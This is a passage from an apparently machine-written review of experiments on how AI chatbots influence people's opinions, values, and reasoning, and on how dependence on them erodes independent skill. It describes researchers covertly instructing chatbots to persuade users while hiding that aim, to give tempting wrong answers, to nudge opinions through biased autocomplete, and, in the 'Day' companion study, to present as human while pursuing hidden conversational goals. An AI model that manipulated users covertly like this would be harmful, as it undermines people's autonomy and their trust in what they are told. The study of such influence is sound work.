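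Together with the No Facts result, this makes length alone an unlikely explanation for persuasion. The number of claims is a more likely one, at least up to a point. An experiment could help separate the two effects by giving people the same five arguments in either 100 or 300 words, and comparing both with 15 arguments in 300 words.

### Evidence or pressure

Someone who changes their mind after reading 37 claims may be thinking well or may simply have given in. The change doesn't count against their epistemic autonomy if they made it because of the reasons given.

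There is a good case that people in the conspiracy experiments used their own judgment when they changed their minds. Someone who thinks NASA faked the moon landing may never have heard that the flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out. Accepting that explanation is an exercise of judgment, and it would be strange to withhold it to protect the person's autonomy. GPT-4 changed few minds when it offered stories and sympathy instead of arguments, and it was about as effective without an instruction to persuade as with one. In *Just the Facts*, the baseline conversations also worked slightly better on beliefs that another model rated false or mostly false, reducing belief by 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 overall. In an earlier experiment, people who scored higher on a scale of open-minded thinking had changed their beliefs more, although they filled in that scale about 12 days after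 the chat.

The opposing argument is that the number of claims reflects the AI's instructions and speed, so a listener persuaded by the number is responding to something unrelated to the truth. Three witnesses are better than one because each would have said something different if the facts had been different, but an AI instructed to defend a policy will find 37 claims in its favour whether the policy is good or bad. The listener also has little chance to check the claims. The median conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds per claim, including the time spent typing replies.

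People in those experiments struggled to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The researchers suggest that a rapid stream of claims could leave people better informed or "drowning in information".

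A defender of the first view can answer that nobody checks most of what they learn. If about four in five of an AI's claims are accurate, believing them by default is a sensible policy that sometimes goes wrong. The opinions also don't seem especially shallow. Theories of persuasion predict that attitudes people adopt without much thought should fade sooner, but after five to ten months, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect.

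Even if every claim is true, a one-sided selection can still mislead anyone who assumes it is a fair sample. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested what happens when people know the selection is one-sided. They had 1,500 UK adults discuss policy with a chatbot that used the evidence strategy from the 2025 experiments. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without disclosure and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as an AI. When participants could also read its instructions, including one to hide its persuasive aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

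The chatbot itself worked the same way in all three groups, so about half of its effect depended on people not knowing what it was trying to do. This supports the autonomy objection, since people gave the claims more weight than they would have done with full information. It also shows that people can discount one-sided evidence when they know about it, and that much of the effect survives when they do. (Some of the drop may have been a reaction to the attempt at concealment.)

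Conspiracy beliefs may be different. When the researchers warned participants that GPT-4 would try to change their minds, belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out that the warning halved the effect. A difference would make sense, because the evidence on most conspiracy theories is lopsided, so a one-sided list isn't very misleading. On a disputed policy, a capable AI could have produced an equally long list for the other side.

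The autonomy objection is therefore stronger for contested questions than for plain errors of fact, and whether to accept a job offer is more like a contested question. The woman in the earlier example has good reason to consider what the assistant wrote about pay, promotion, security and the commute, but much less reason to be impressed that it made four points for accepting, because it could probably have found four for staying where she was.

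## Who steers the conversation: initiative and turn-taking

An assistant can influence a decision without arguing for anything. Choosing which points the person weighs may be enough. Initiative in conversation means setting the next topic, question or task, and it is central to sequential dominance.

### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, each of which set a person's own interests against their ties to other people. In one, someone must choose between taking a better-paid, more senior job in another city and staying in a city that they and their partner like. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation.

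Participants dealt with the first and third dilemmas alone. For the second, 150 chatted for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told each model to act as a thinking partner without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words, which restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

After each dilemma, participants read 19 short descriptions of people and rated from 1 to 6 how much each one resembled them. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating, so that the scores showed what mattered to them relative to other things, and calculated a personal-focus score:

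$$\text{Personal focus}=\frac{4\,\text{OC}+3\,\text{SE}}{7}-\frac{5\,\text{CO}+5\,\text{ST}}{10}$$

OC is openness to change (such as independence and new experiences), SE is self-enhancement (success and status), CO is conservation (security and tradition), and ST is self-transcendence (concern for others). Each weight is the number of descriptions of that kind. A score above zero means that a person's own interests come first.

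All four groups started below zero. After the second dilemma, the three chat groups had moved above it, and their scores had risen more than those of the people who only read:

| Model | Median first reply | Shift compared with reading group | Shift in standard deviations (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 151 words | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 191 words | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 87 words | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

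Most of the shift came from higher ratings of success and status. Participants' raw ratings of concern for others hardly changed.

By the third dilemma, the chat groups no longer differed detectably from the reading group. Their scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the reading group's had risen by 0.11, so the reading group's rise accounted for roughly a third of the narrowing. Rahman and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot told to change people's moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later.

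The number of words participants received didn't predict how far they shifted. Claude's first replies were more than twice as long as Gemini's, but the difference between their effects was small enough to be chance. The estimated shift was 0.03 points smaller for every 100 extra words, with an interval from about 0.10 smaller to about 0.04 larger. This is evidence against length as the cause, but it isn't conclusive, because at the top of that range 500 extra words would add 0.2 points, around half of the shift.

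### How a list can lean

Each chat began with the same scripted message, in which the participant asked for the main things to consider. The participant led in the sense of making the opening move, but the message let the model choose the topics.

Each model's replies on a given dilemma also varied little between participants. On a measure where 1 means identical in meaning, their average similarity was between 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the participants' own messages. Part of the difference may be because short messages vary more than long ones. Even so, participants seem to have received much the same material whatever they wrote.

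Suppose a model answers the question about the job in another city with three points about career and one about the partner. Every point may be fair and relevant, and the model recommends nothing, as it said it would, but the reader now has three reasons to think about career and only one to think about the relationship. Rahman and colleagues suggest that ideas a person has just encountered influence the next judgment more strongly and then lose that influence, which fits the timing of the shift. The long recommendation in the job-offer example was unbalanced in a similar way. It covered pay, promotion, security and the commute, which all concern the woman herself, and didn't mention her colleagues.

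This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers cite earlier studies in which commercial models expressed values typical of rich Western countries, but they didn't show that the chats in this study dwelt on personal interests, or that people's values shifted further when the chats did. They did find that participants borrowed from their chats. The advice people wrote shared more words and ideas with the messages they had received than with those the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. But how much a participant borrowed didn't explain how far their values shifted.

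The groups that talked to a model also typically spent 3.7 minutes more on the second dilemma than the group that read, and they had to send five messages or wait until the time ran out. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time and reflection. The models were also free to add new considerations, which the fixed text deliberately did not do. A better comparison group would read somebody else's chat about the same dilemma for the same number of minutes.

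The researchers also did not score which option the advice favored. The experiment shows that talking to a model can briefly change what people say matters to them, but not whether anyone went on to recommend the job instead of the partner.

### Suggestions that arrive mid-sentence

Autocomplete takes the initiative on a smaller scale by suggesting the next words whenever a writer pauses. In an early experiment for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others used an assistant built on GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly set to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant's suggestion appeared letter by letter in grey,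 and the writer could accept it one word at a time.

Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people who wrote with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. They were also significantly more likely to hold the assistant's opinion in a survey afterwards. Because the comparison group saw no suggestions, the experiment couldn't show whether the arguments themselves changed people's minds or whether receiving them while writing mattered.

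*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Interactive suggestions changed users' attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as static text, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect.

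A suggestion may have more influence when it arrives while someone is still deciding what to say, which would support the hypothesis about answers that come before the user has thought. Or the reason may simply be that a writer can skim a list of arguments once and forget it, while grey text keeps appearing where they are looking.

Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had changed. Warning them before or after the task made no difference.

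That seems to conflict with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where a chatbot lost about half of its persuasive effect once people could read its instructions. But someone who has read the instructions knows which side the chatbot will argue for and how, and can discount its claims. A general warning about bias gives a writer much less information, and it is harder to act on if they can no longer tell which of their ideas came from the grey text. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has yet compared the two warnings in the same experiment.

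Such assistants don't seem to push a particular position by default. At first, Jakesch and colleagues told the model which side to take only once, before the start of the essay. When a writer argued strongly for the other side, the model's suggestions followed the writer. To prevent this, the researchers had to repeat the instruction in hidden text just before the writer's latest sentence.

### Stories in which the model follows

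People kept the lead when they wrote fiction with a model. Fundal and Bizzoni (2026), in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, collected 87 stories, each written by one participant and one of four models. The participant began, and the two alternated until each had written ten turns. People averaged 26 words per turn and models 29, so neither side could dominate by writing more.

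To find out who shaped the story, the researchers had another language model estimate how predictable each word was. A word's surprisal, in bits, is

$$s(w)=-\log_2 p(w\mid\text{preceding text})$$

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. The novelty of a turn is the average surprisal of its words given the story so far, minus their average surprisal without the story. Novelty is usually negative because knowing the story makes the next turn easier to predict, and it is closer to zero when the story helps less.

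People introduced more new material than models did, with an average novelty of −1.42 compared with −2.08. Fundal and Bizzoni used the same method to measure how much each turn helped predict the partner's next one. On average, a person's turn reduced the surprisal of the model's reply by 1.03 bits, while a model's turn reduced the surprisal of the person's next turn by 0.68 bits. In one story, the participant introduced a small-town girl, and the model added that she felt trapped by her routine. When the participant later introduced a smuggling plot involving hollow tubing from Pakistan, the model had the girl wonder about it.

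The results may make people look more original than they are, because a language model may predict other models' prose more easily than human prose. The researchers also had no stories by pairs of people, so they can't say whether the first author of any story tends to lead.

The task also favored people, who wrote the first line and could take the plot anywhere, while the model had to stop after about 30 words. In the value experiment, the scripted opening was instead a request for the model to decide what was worth considering. An assistant expanding a short request into hundreds of words may also have to introduce its own material, as happened with the unrequested nutrition section in the gym plan.

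A model can follow its partner's lead and still consistently shift the conversation in one direction. In the storytelling study, the models matched the emotional tone of their partner's last turn more closely than people did, but their turns were slightly more positive on average. A difference that small would be hard to notice in a single story.

### A chatbot that speaks first

Most assistants wait for the user to type. "Day", the companion bot in the study by Yun and colleagues, opened the conversation itself, for instance by asking how the person had slept. Before each session, one model read all the earlier chats and wrote a set of goals, such as exploring why a participant felt guilty. A second model then conducted the conversation with those goals in its instructions. Some weeks Day kept asking about one subject, and other weeks it claimed to be bored and changed the subject.

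Eleven of the 22 participants said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. One recalled that she was "just responding to Day, who had more control". Another felt dragged along at Day's pace with no time to pause, and complained that it kept returning to law school after she tried to change the subject.

Other participants took back the lead. One answered Day's questions with questions of her own, so that, as she put it, "he would work for me, not me for him". In Itakura's terms, she made Day's controlling moves fail. Another found the session annoying and ended it after ten messages, and a third began interviewing Day.

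Four participants liked it when the chatbot, Day, took the initiative, and one of them thought it asked better follow-up questions than people do. Another participant said that when she vented to ChatGPT, it agreed with her and she continued to spiral, whereas Day changed the subject, which changed her train of thought. Twelve participants acted on Day's suggestions, including one who visited a bookstore with his girlfriend.

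Yun and colleagues measured control as people described it in interviews after going through their transcripts. They didn't count the topics each side introduced, and had no comparison group using a chatbot that waited for the user. They had also told Day to present itself as human, which irritated some participants for reasons unrelated to initiative.

Interviews of this kind can reveal steering that people notice, such as a fourth question about law school, but they probably wouldn't reveal the influence in the autocomplete experiments, which most people were unaware of. Even with Day, all 22 participants saw their conversations differently after the researchers showed them its goals, and one concluded that Day had been "the mastermind". Twelve wanted ways to limit it, such as telling it not to change the subject until they were ready.

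### When every sound counts as a turn

Unlike a typed assistant, one that speaks can interrupt the user. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) studied video recordings of people in France talking to machines. Some were museum visitors who met Pepper, a robot with scripted answers, in 2022. Others talked to ChatGPT's voice mode on their phones at home in 2025, while playing cards or reading the newspaper.

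ChatGPT and Pepper appear to have decided when to speak in much the same way, though ChatGPT's answers were far more sophisticated. The software waits until the person has been silent for a certain length of time, treats that as the end of their turn and replies. It can therefore mistake a pause to think for the end of a turn. It may also answer "uh huh" as if it were a new turn, when a human speaker would hear it as encouragement to go on. It can even reply to a remark meant for somebody else in the room.

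To avoid this, the people in the recordings used gestures the machine couldn't detect, or held what the researchers call "aside sequences", exchanges designed so that it wouldn't detect them. One woman using a voice assistant for the first time began with the habits of ordinary conversation and gradually gave them up.

Any sound can make such a system stop talking, which in one sense gives the user a lot of power. But the user can't easily make small noises of agreement or doubt while listening, as people normally do, and can't stay silent for long without losing the turn. This might affect the user's thinking, because someone who needs five seconds to find an objection could hear the next paragraph first.

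Rudaz and colleagues didn't test that possibility. They closely analysed a few short scenes, one of which includes the first author, and documented when people spoke, how they phrased things and when they kept quiet. They didn't ask whether people felt in control or measure what they understood. Newer systems that predict the end of a turn from intonation and meaning may interrupt less, though the researchers found that few commercial products used them at the time.

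### Suggesting the next question

A typed assistant can take initiative in a milder way by suggesting what the user might ask next. Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, tried this with computer science students who were building a web application over four months. The analysis of behaviour included 64 of the 93 students who started. All of them used GPT-4, which was current when the project began in 2023.

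The researchers assigned whole project teams to one of three versions of a chatbot. The control group used an ordinary chatbot. A context version received information about the project and the student's stated purpose for the chat. A proactive version suggested follow-up questions and better wording for the student's prompt, and gave advice on using the chatbot.

Students sent an average of 3.1 prompts per conversation with the control version, 3.6 with the context version and 3.3 with the proactive one, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The proactive group rated its chatbot as more helpful, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.9 in the control group. However, only 47 students answered the first monthly survey and 13 answered the last, and those who kept answering may have been the ones who liked their chatbot.

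Students had to choose a purpose before each conversation. The control group chose "language question", meaning a question about a programming language or framework, 31% of the time. The proactive group chose it about 12% of the time and more often asked for code. This difference could be read as a sign that the suggestions steered students away from learning and towards finishing the product.

The context group doesn't fit that explanation, because it received no suggestions, yet only about 2% of its conversations began as language questions. Because teams shared a project and its problems, a few teams with unusual needs could produce much of the difference. The labels were also unreliable. Of the 135 conversations the researchers read, only 39% stuck entirely to the purpose the student had chosen, and many conversations labeled as requests for code included questions about the language.

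Wittig and colleagues' check on those labels comes closest to measuring whether students kept to their own plan. In the control group, 27% of the conversations they read began with a prompt that didn't match the stated purpose, and 62% contained a mismatch by the end. In the proactive group, 53% contained a mismatch, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. In all three groups, the first mismatch typically came at the second prompt, after the student had read the chatbot's first answer. That answer may have steered the next question, or the students may simply have needed to understand the code it gave them.

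## Accepting the assistant's answer on reasoning tests

Reasoning tests have an answer key, which makes it easier to tell whether following the assistant left someone worse off than it is with essays, stories and moral dilemmas. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people a reasoning test and a chatbot that, without their knowledge, was right on some questions and wrong on others. The preprint reports three preregistered experiments (the hypotheses were recorded before data collection), with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, each trial being one person's answer to one question.

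### A test built around tempting mistakes

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, consists of short problems, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half the lake? Many people think of 24 days. The right answer is 47, because the patch doubles from half the lake to the whole lake on the last day.

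Shaw and Nave used seven problems of this kind, reworded so that people who knew the originals would be less likely to recognize them. Participants with access to the chatbot, GPT-4o, could choose whether to use it on each question and could ask it anything. If they asked about the problem in front of them, a hidden prompt made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. On the lily-pad problem, the wrong response would have confidently explained why the answer was 24.

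Study 1 had 359 participants and took place in a university laboratory. Participants without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with a chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave summarize this as a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15, though the loss is closer to 14.

These averages include the nearly half of questions on which people never opened the chat. When people consulted the chatbot, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

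The 80% figure overstates the harm. The chatbot's wrong answer was the mistake people tend to make by themselves, so anyone who had already settled on 24 before asking the chatbot counts as having followed it. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, the 14-point drop across all questions means a drop of about 27 points on the questions where people opened it. About 80 of every 100 people who received a wrong answer gave it as their own, but on that assumption only about 27 of them would otherwise have been right.

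Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65% to 77%. Some of that increase was justified, because the chatbot was right about half the time and so people with access scored about 51% overall, compared with 46% for those without. But the gap between confidence and accuracy still grew, from about 20 points to about 26. People who received more wrong answers from the chatbot weren't detectably less confident, but participants gave only one rating for the whole test. In Study 3, participants rated each answer separately and were equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

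### Time limits, rewards and feedback

In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each question. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed question. On that question, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%.

Shaw and Nave expected people in a hurry to rely on the chatbot more. In fact, they opened it on 50% of questions, compared with 54% for people without a time limit, and they were no more likely to follow its answers. But the time limit did make a correct chatbot very useful. People who opened the chat at least twice got 71% of the questions right under time pressure when the chatbot was right, well above what people managed alone with unlimited time. When it was wrong, they got 12% right. (Shaw and Nave counted questions that people ran out of time on as wrong, which lowers both figures.)

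In Study 3, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious of the chatbot overall.

The people given both money and feedback still scored only 46% when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% on the question where they had no chatbot. It's unclear whether the money or the feedback helped more, because no one got just one of them. Money gives people a reason to check the chatbot's answers, but feedback also lets them know that it makes mistakes.

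People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In Study 1, each standard deviation increase in trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the test, so someone who had caught the chatbot in a mistake may have reported less trust because of it.

People who did well on a short intelligence test were better at resisting the chatbot's wrong answers in Study 1 and in the three studies combined, though not in Study 2. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard also did better when the chatbot was wrong. In Study 1, they opened the chat less often but weren't reliably better at rejecting its answers once they had opened it, so their advantage may have come mostly from not asking.

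### How often the AI has to be right

In Study 1, a chatbot that was wrong about half the time still raised the average score by about five points. Shaw and Nave's rounded figures make it possible to estimate how unreliable it would have to be before people were better off without it, although this calculation is not their own. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the AI is right, and suppose the gain of 25 points and the loss of 15 stay constant. The average change in a person's score is then

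$$25p-15(1-p)=40p-15$$

This is zero when *p* is 0.375, so access helps on average once the AI is right more than 37.5% of the time. The same calculation with the exact percentages gives slightly different results for each group:

| Group | Correct without chatbot | Correct when chatbot right | Correct when chatbot wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
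| Study 3, control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The break-even point is higher for people who do better alone, because they have more right answers to lose. Someone who accepts every AI answer will score as well as the AI does, so they benefit only if it is right more often than they would be alone. For participants in Study 1, the AI would have to be right more than 46% of the time. Their actual break-even point was lower because they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones.

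The two effects probably wouldn't stay constant, since people might check a more accurate AI less. But even if they stopped checking, the break-even point in Study 1 would rise only to about 46%, and real assistants do far better than that on these problems. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), a test of an AI system called Jev, gives earlier results for 150 new questions of the same type, with people answering 38% correctly and ChatGPT-4, a 2023 model, 96%. ChatGPT-4 almost never gave the tempting wrong answer, so a real assistant would rarely make the mistake that Shaw and Nave's hidden prompts produced on such questions.

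The average counts every right answer equally, but an error that nobody notices can be especially harmful. Someone confident in the chatbot's answer probably won't look it up, whereas someone unsure of their own answer may. If losing a right answer does three times as much harm as gaining one does good, the break-even point rises from 37.5% to 64%. If it does ten times as much, the break-even point is 86%.

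A test score also does not measure what people might have learned by working on the problem themselves. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students retained less knowledge when they used generative AI for mathematics, a loss that would appear only later.

### Surrender or reasonable trust?

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, for example to a calculator, but keeps reasoning about the whole. Cognitive surrender is close to deference as defined earlier, but it also implies that the person has stopped thinking about the problem.

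Shaw and Nave measured the two by looking at trials where people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. A trial counted as surrender if the participant gave the chatbot's answer, and as offloading if they rejected it and answered correctly. Across the three studies, 73.2% of these trials were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one.

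This method infers how people thought from their answers. Suppose one participant copies "24" without reading the explanation, while another works on the problem, makes the usual mistake and finds that the chatbot agrees. Both trials count as surrender, although the second participant thought about the problem. Even without AI, a wrong answer on this test isn't good evidence that someone didn't try. *Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) used response times and found that unwillingness to think hard plays only a limited role in people's mistakes.

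Some participants may have sensibly decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes relying on AI advice as a second-order decision, a choice about how to decide. People often make such choices in advance to save effort later. Someone who has found ChatGPT reliable on short puzzles might therefore make it a policy to accept its answers to them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a standard from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski that would justify this policy. By that standard, a source has authority for you if you reasonably judge that it is more likely than you to reach the right answer.

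By that standard, many participants had good reason to defer. On problems like these, people alone are right less than half the time, and the real ChatGPT is almost always right. The researchers had secretly made the study's assistant much less reliable, so its wrong answers show that trusting an assistant can lead to mistakes, but not that participants were unreasonable to trust it. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave also accepts that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it".

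A person can check these answers in a few seconds, but only if they think of the check. If the lily pads covered half the lake on day 24, they would cover all of it on day 25, not day 48. Even people working alone with unlimited time missed more than half of the problems. This weakens the main objection to accepting the assistant's answer, which is that skipping such a quick check looks careless even if the assistant is usually reliable.

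The results with feedback are harder to explain as reasonable trust. Participants learned after every question whether they had been right, and the chatbot was wrong half the time, which made it less accurate than they were by themselves. They still accepted 58% of its wrong answers. Some of this is understandable, because participants had little chance to notice a pattern in the first few questions. In a clearer test, researchers would record people's answers before they opened the chat, and tell some of them from the start that the chatbot was wrong half the time. If the people who were told this still followed most of its wrong answers without checking them, reasonable trust would be a poor explanation.

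### Questions people could decline to answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) followed up on Shaw and Nave's work in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They tried to rule out the possibility that people were delegating sensibly by using an AI that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose Step 3.5 Flash as the AI because it usually made up answers to these questions. Participants could always decline to answer.

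In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the third, without rewards for accuracy, people with AI were more confident than those without it (an average of 76 out of 100, compared with 30) but gave fewer correct answers (10%, compared with 28%). The AI therefore led some people to give up answers they would have got right, in addition to filling gaps in their knowledge.

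Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Newer models often answered most of the same questions correctly, so a person used to a good assistant could reasonably have expected useful answers. The design therefore can't show that people were foolish to delegate, only that delegating turned out badly.

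Money made a small difference here too. In the third experiment, some people earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they thought they were probably right. Those with AI access declined to answer 2% of the time, no more than a similar group without rewards. Their average confidence was 74, so most of them must have expected to gain by answering. In the next experiment, the researchers repeated the reward rule before every question, and people with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 2% without rewards. They also consulted the AI less and got more answers right.

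### An available answer or a dominant speaker?

Shaw and Nave varied whether the chatbot was right, but not how much it wrote or who led the conversation. Participants decided whether to open the chat and what to ask, and the chatbot replied with an answer and a short explanation. No group received the same answers from another source, such as a printed answer sheet with mistakes in it. The experiments therefore show that people defer to an available answer, which is different from deferring to a speaker who dominates the conversation. Longer explanations can also raise confidence, but the experiments didn't test whether they would make people follow more wrong answers.

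The last of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing initiative, because the AI's advice appeared automatically. Without rewards, people declined to answer 1% of the time and got 7% of the questions right, compared with 2% and 11% in the previous experiment, where people had to ask for the advice. Unrequested advice may therefore do slightly more harm, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two experiments. The rate of declining also had little room to fall, because it was already only 2% when people had to ask.

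## Effort and skill after the assistant is taken away

Shaw and Nave measured how well people did while the chatbot was still available. To find out whether such help also deprives people of useful practice, researchers have to take the assistant away and measure how well people do without it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments, with 1,222 American adults, that tested how people performed after an AI assistant was taken away. The experiments also measured whether people kept trying, to look for disengagement.

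### Twelve problems with help, three without

In the first experiment, 191 people worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and 163 worked through the same problems alone. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems. (The instructions had mentioned that ChatGPT would be missing for some problems, but not which ones.)

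Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treated a skip as a decision to stop trying. This is a rough measure of persistence, because someone who struggles for four minutes and then skips counts as less persistent than someone who types a wild guess.

The second experiment used fractions again, with 667 people. The third gave 201 people reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American college admissions test. In all three, people who'd had GPT-5 solved fewer of the final problems:

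| Experiment | Solved, AI group and control | Skipped, AI group and control | Correct among problems attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% | 71% and 83% |
| Fractions with pretest | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% | 79% and 83% |
| Reading | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% | 83% and 90% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. It suggests that skipping explains only part of the gap, because the AI group also made more mistakes on the problems they tried. The difference in skipping was significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second, which was the largest (p = 0.24).

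The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. The researchers kept 185 of the 191 people with AI but only 120 of the 163 without it.

This could account for the whole result. If the two groups were equally able to begin with, about 44 people stayed in the AI group who would have failed on their own. Suppose none of them solved a single test problem. The average for the other 141 would then be

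$$\frac{185\times 0.57}{141}\approx 0.75$$

which is as good as the control group's 74%. If the 44 solved a fifth of the test problems, the others averaged 69%, and the gap shrinks from 17 points to five or six.

The second experiment fixed this with a pretest. Everyone tried three easy fraction problems alone before the AI group got access to GPT-5, and the researchers dropped people who got all three wrong. They excluded similar shares of both groups, about 12% with AI and 13% without. The remaining gap was six points, or roughly a fifth of a problem per person. Among people who got every pretest problem right, it was seven points. Six or seven points is therefore a much better estimate for fractions than 17.

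A smaller problem is that the instructions in the second experiment encouraged the control group, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and take their time. Another is that one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice in both fraction experiments. Control participants had already attempted it, and had seen the correct solution if they got it wrong, while someone in the AI group might only have copied the answer. Part of the gap may therefore come from practice on that exact problem.

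The reading result looks more like a loss of effort than of skill, since five practice questions are unlikely to make anyone a much better reader. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's idea of how long a task should take, so working alone starts to feel slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. People may also have been annoyed at losing the assistant. In the second experiment, the control group lost a sidebar too, but it contained only three worked solutions they had already seen, so they probably missed it less than the other group missed GPT-5.

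### Who asked for answers

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used GPT-5:

| Main use of GPT-5 | People | Solved without it | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 189 (61%) | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarification | 82 (27%) | 76% | 5% |
| No use | 37 (12%) | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use GPT-5, so the results don't establish that asking for answers is harmful and asking for hints is harmless. People who want to get through a task quickly may both ask for answers and skip hard problems later. The groups didn't differ significantly on the pretest, which is some reassurance, but three easy problems are a weak measure of who will persevere with a harder one.

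The people who ignored GPT-5 solved 89% of the test problems, well above the control group, although neither group had any help. Having an assistant and not using it is unlikely to improve anyone's arithmetic, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start. The same kind of difference could exist between people who wanted hints and people who wanted answers.

If taking hints or not using the assistant did no harm, the AI group's six-point loss would come entirely from the 61% who took answers, who would have lost about ten points on average. The data fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. Testing it would require assigning some people to an assistant that gives answers and others to one that gives only hints.

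*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, avoids only part of this problem. Participants who could get help at a lower cost asked for it more often. People who asked for help did worse once it was gone, but this again compares people who made different choices.

### A tutor that kept the solution back

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomized the kind of help given to nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school during the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practiced it, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

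The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control classes had their notes and textbook. A second group had GPT Base, an ordinary chat with GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. If a student was stuck on finding a line parallel to another, for example, GPT Tutor was to begin by asking what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

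| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
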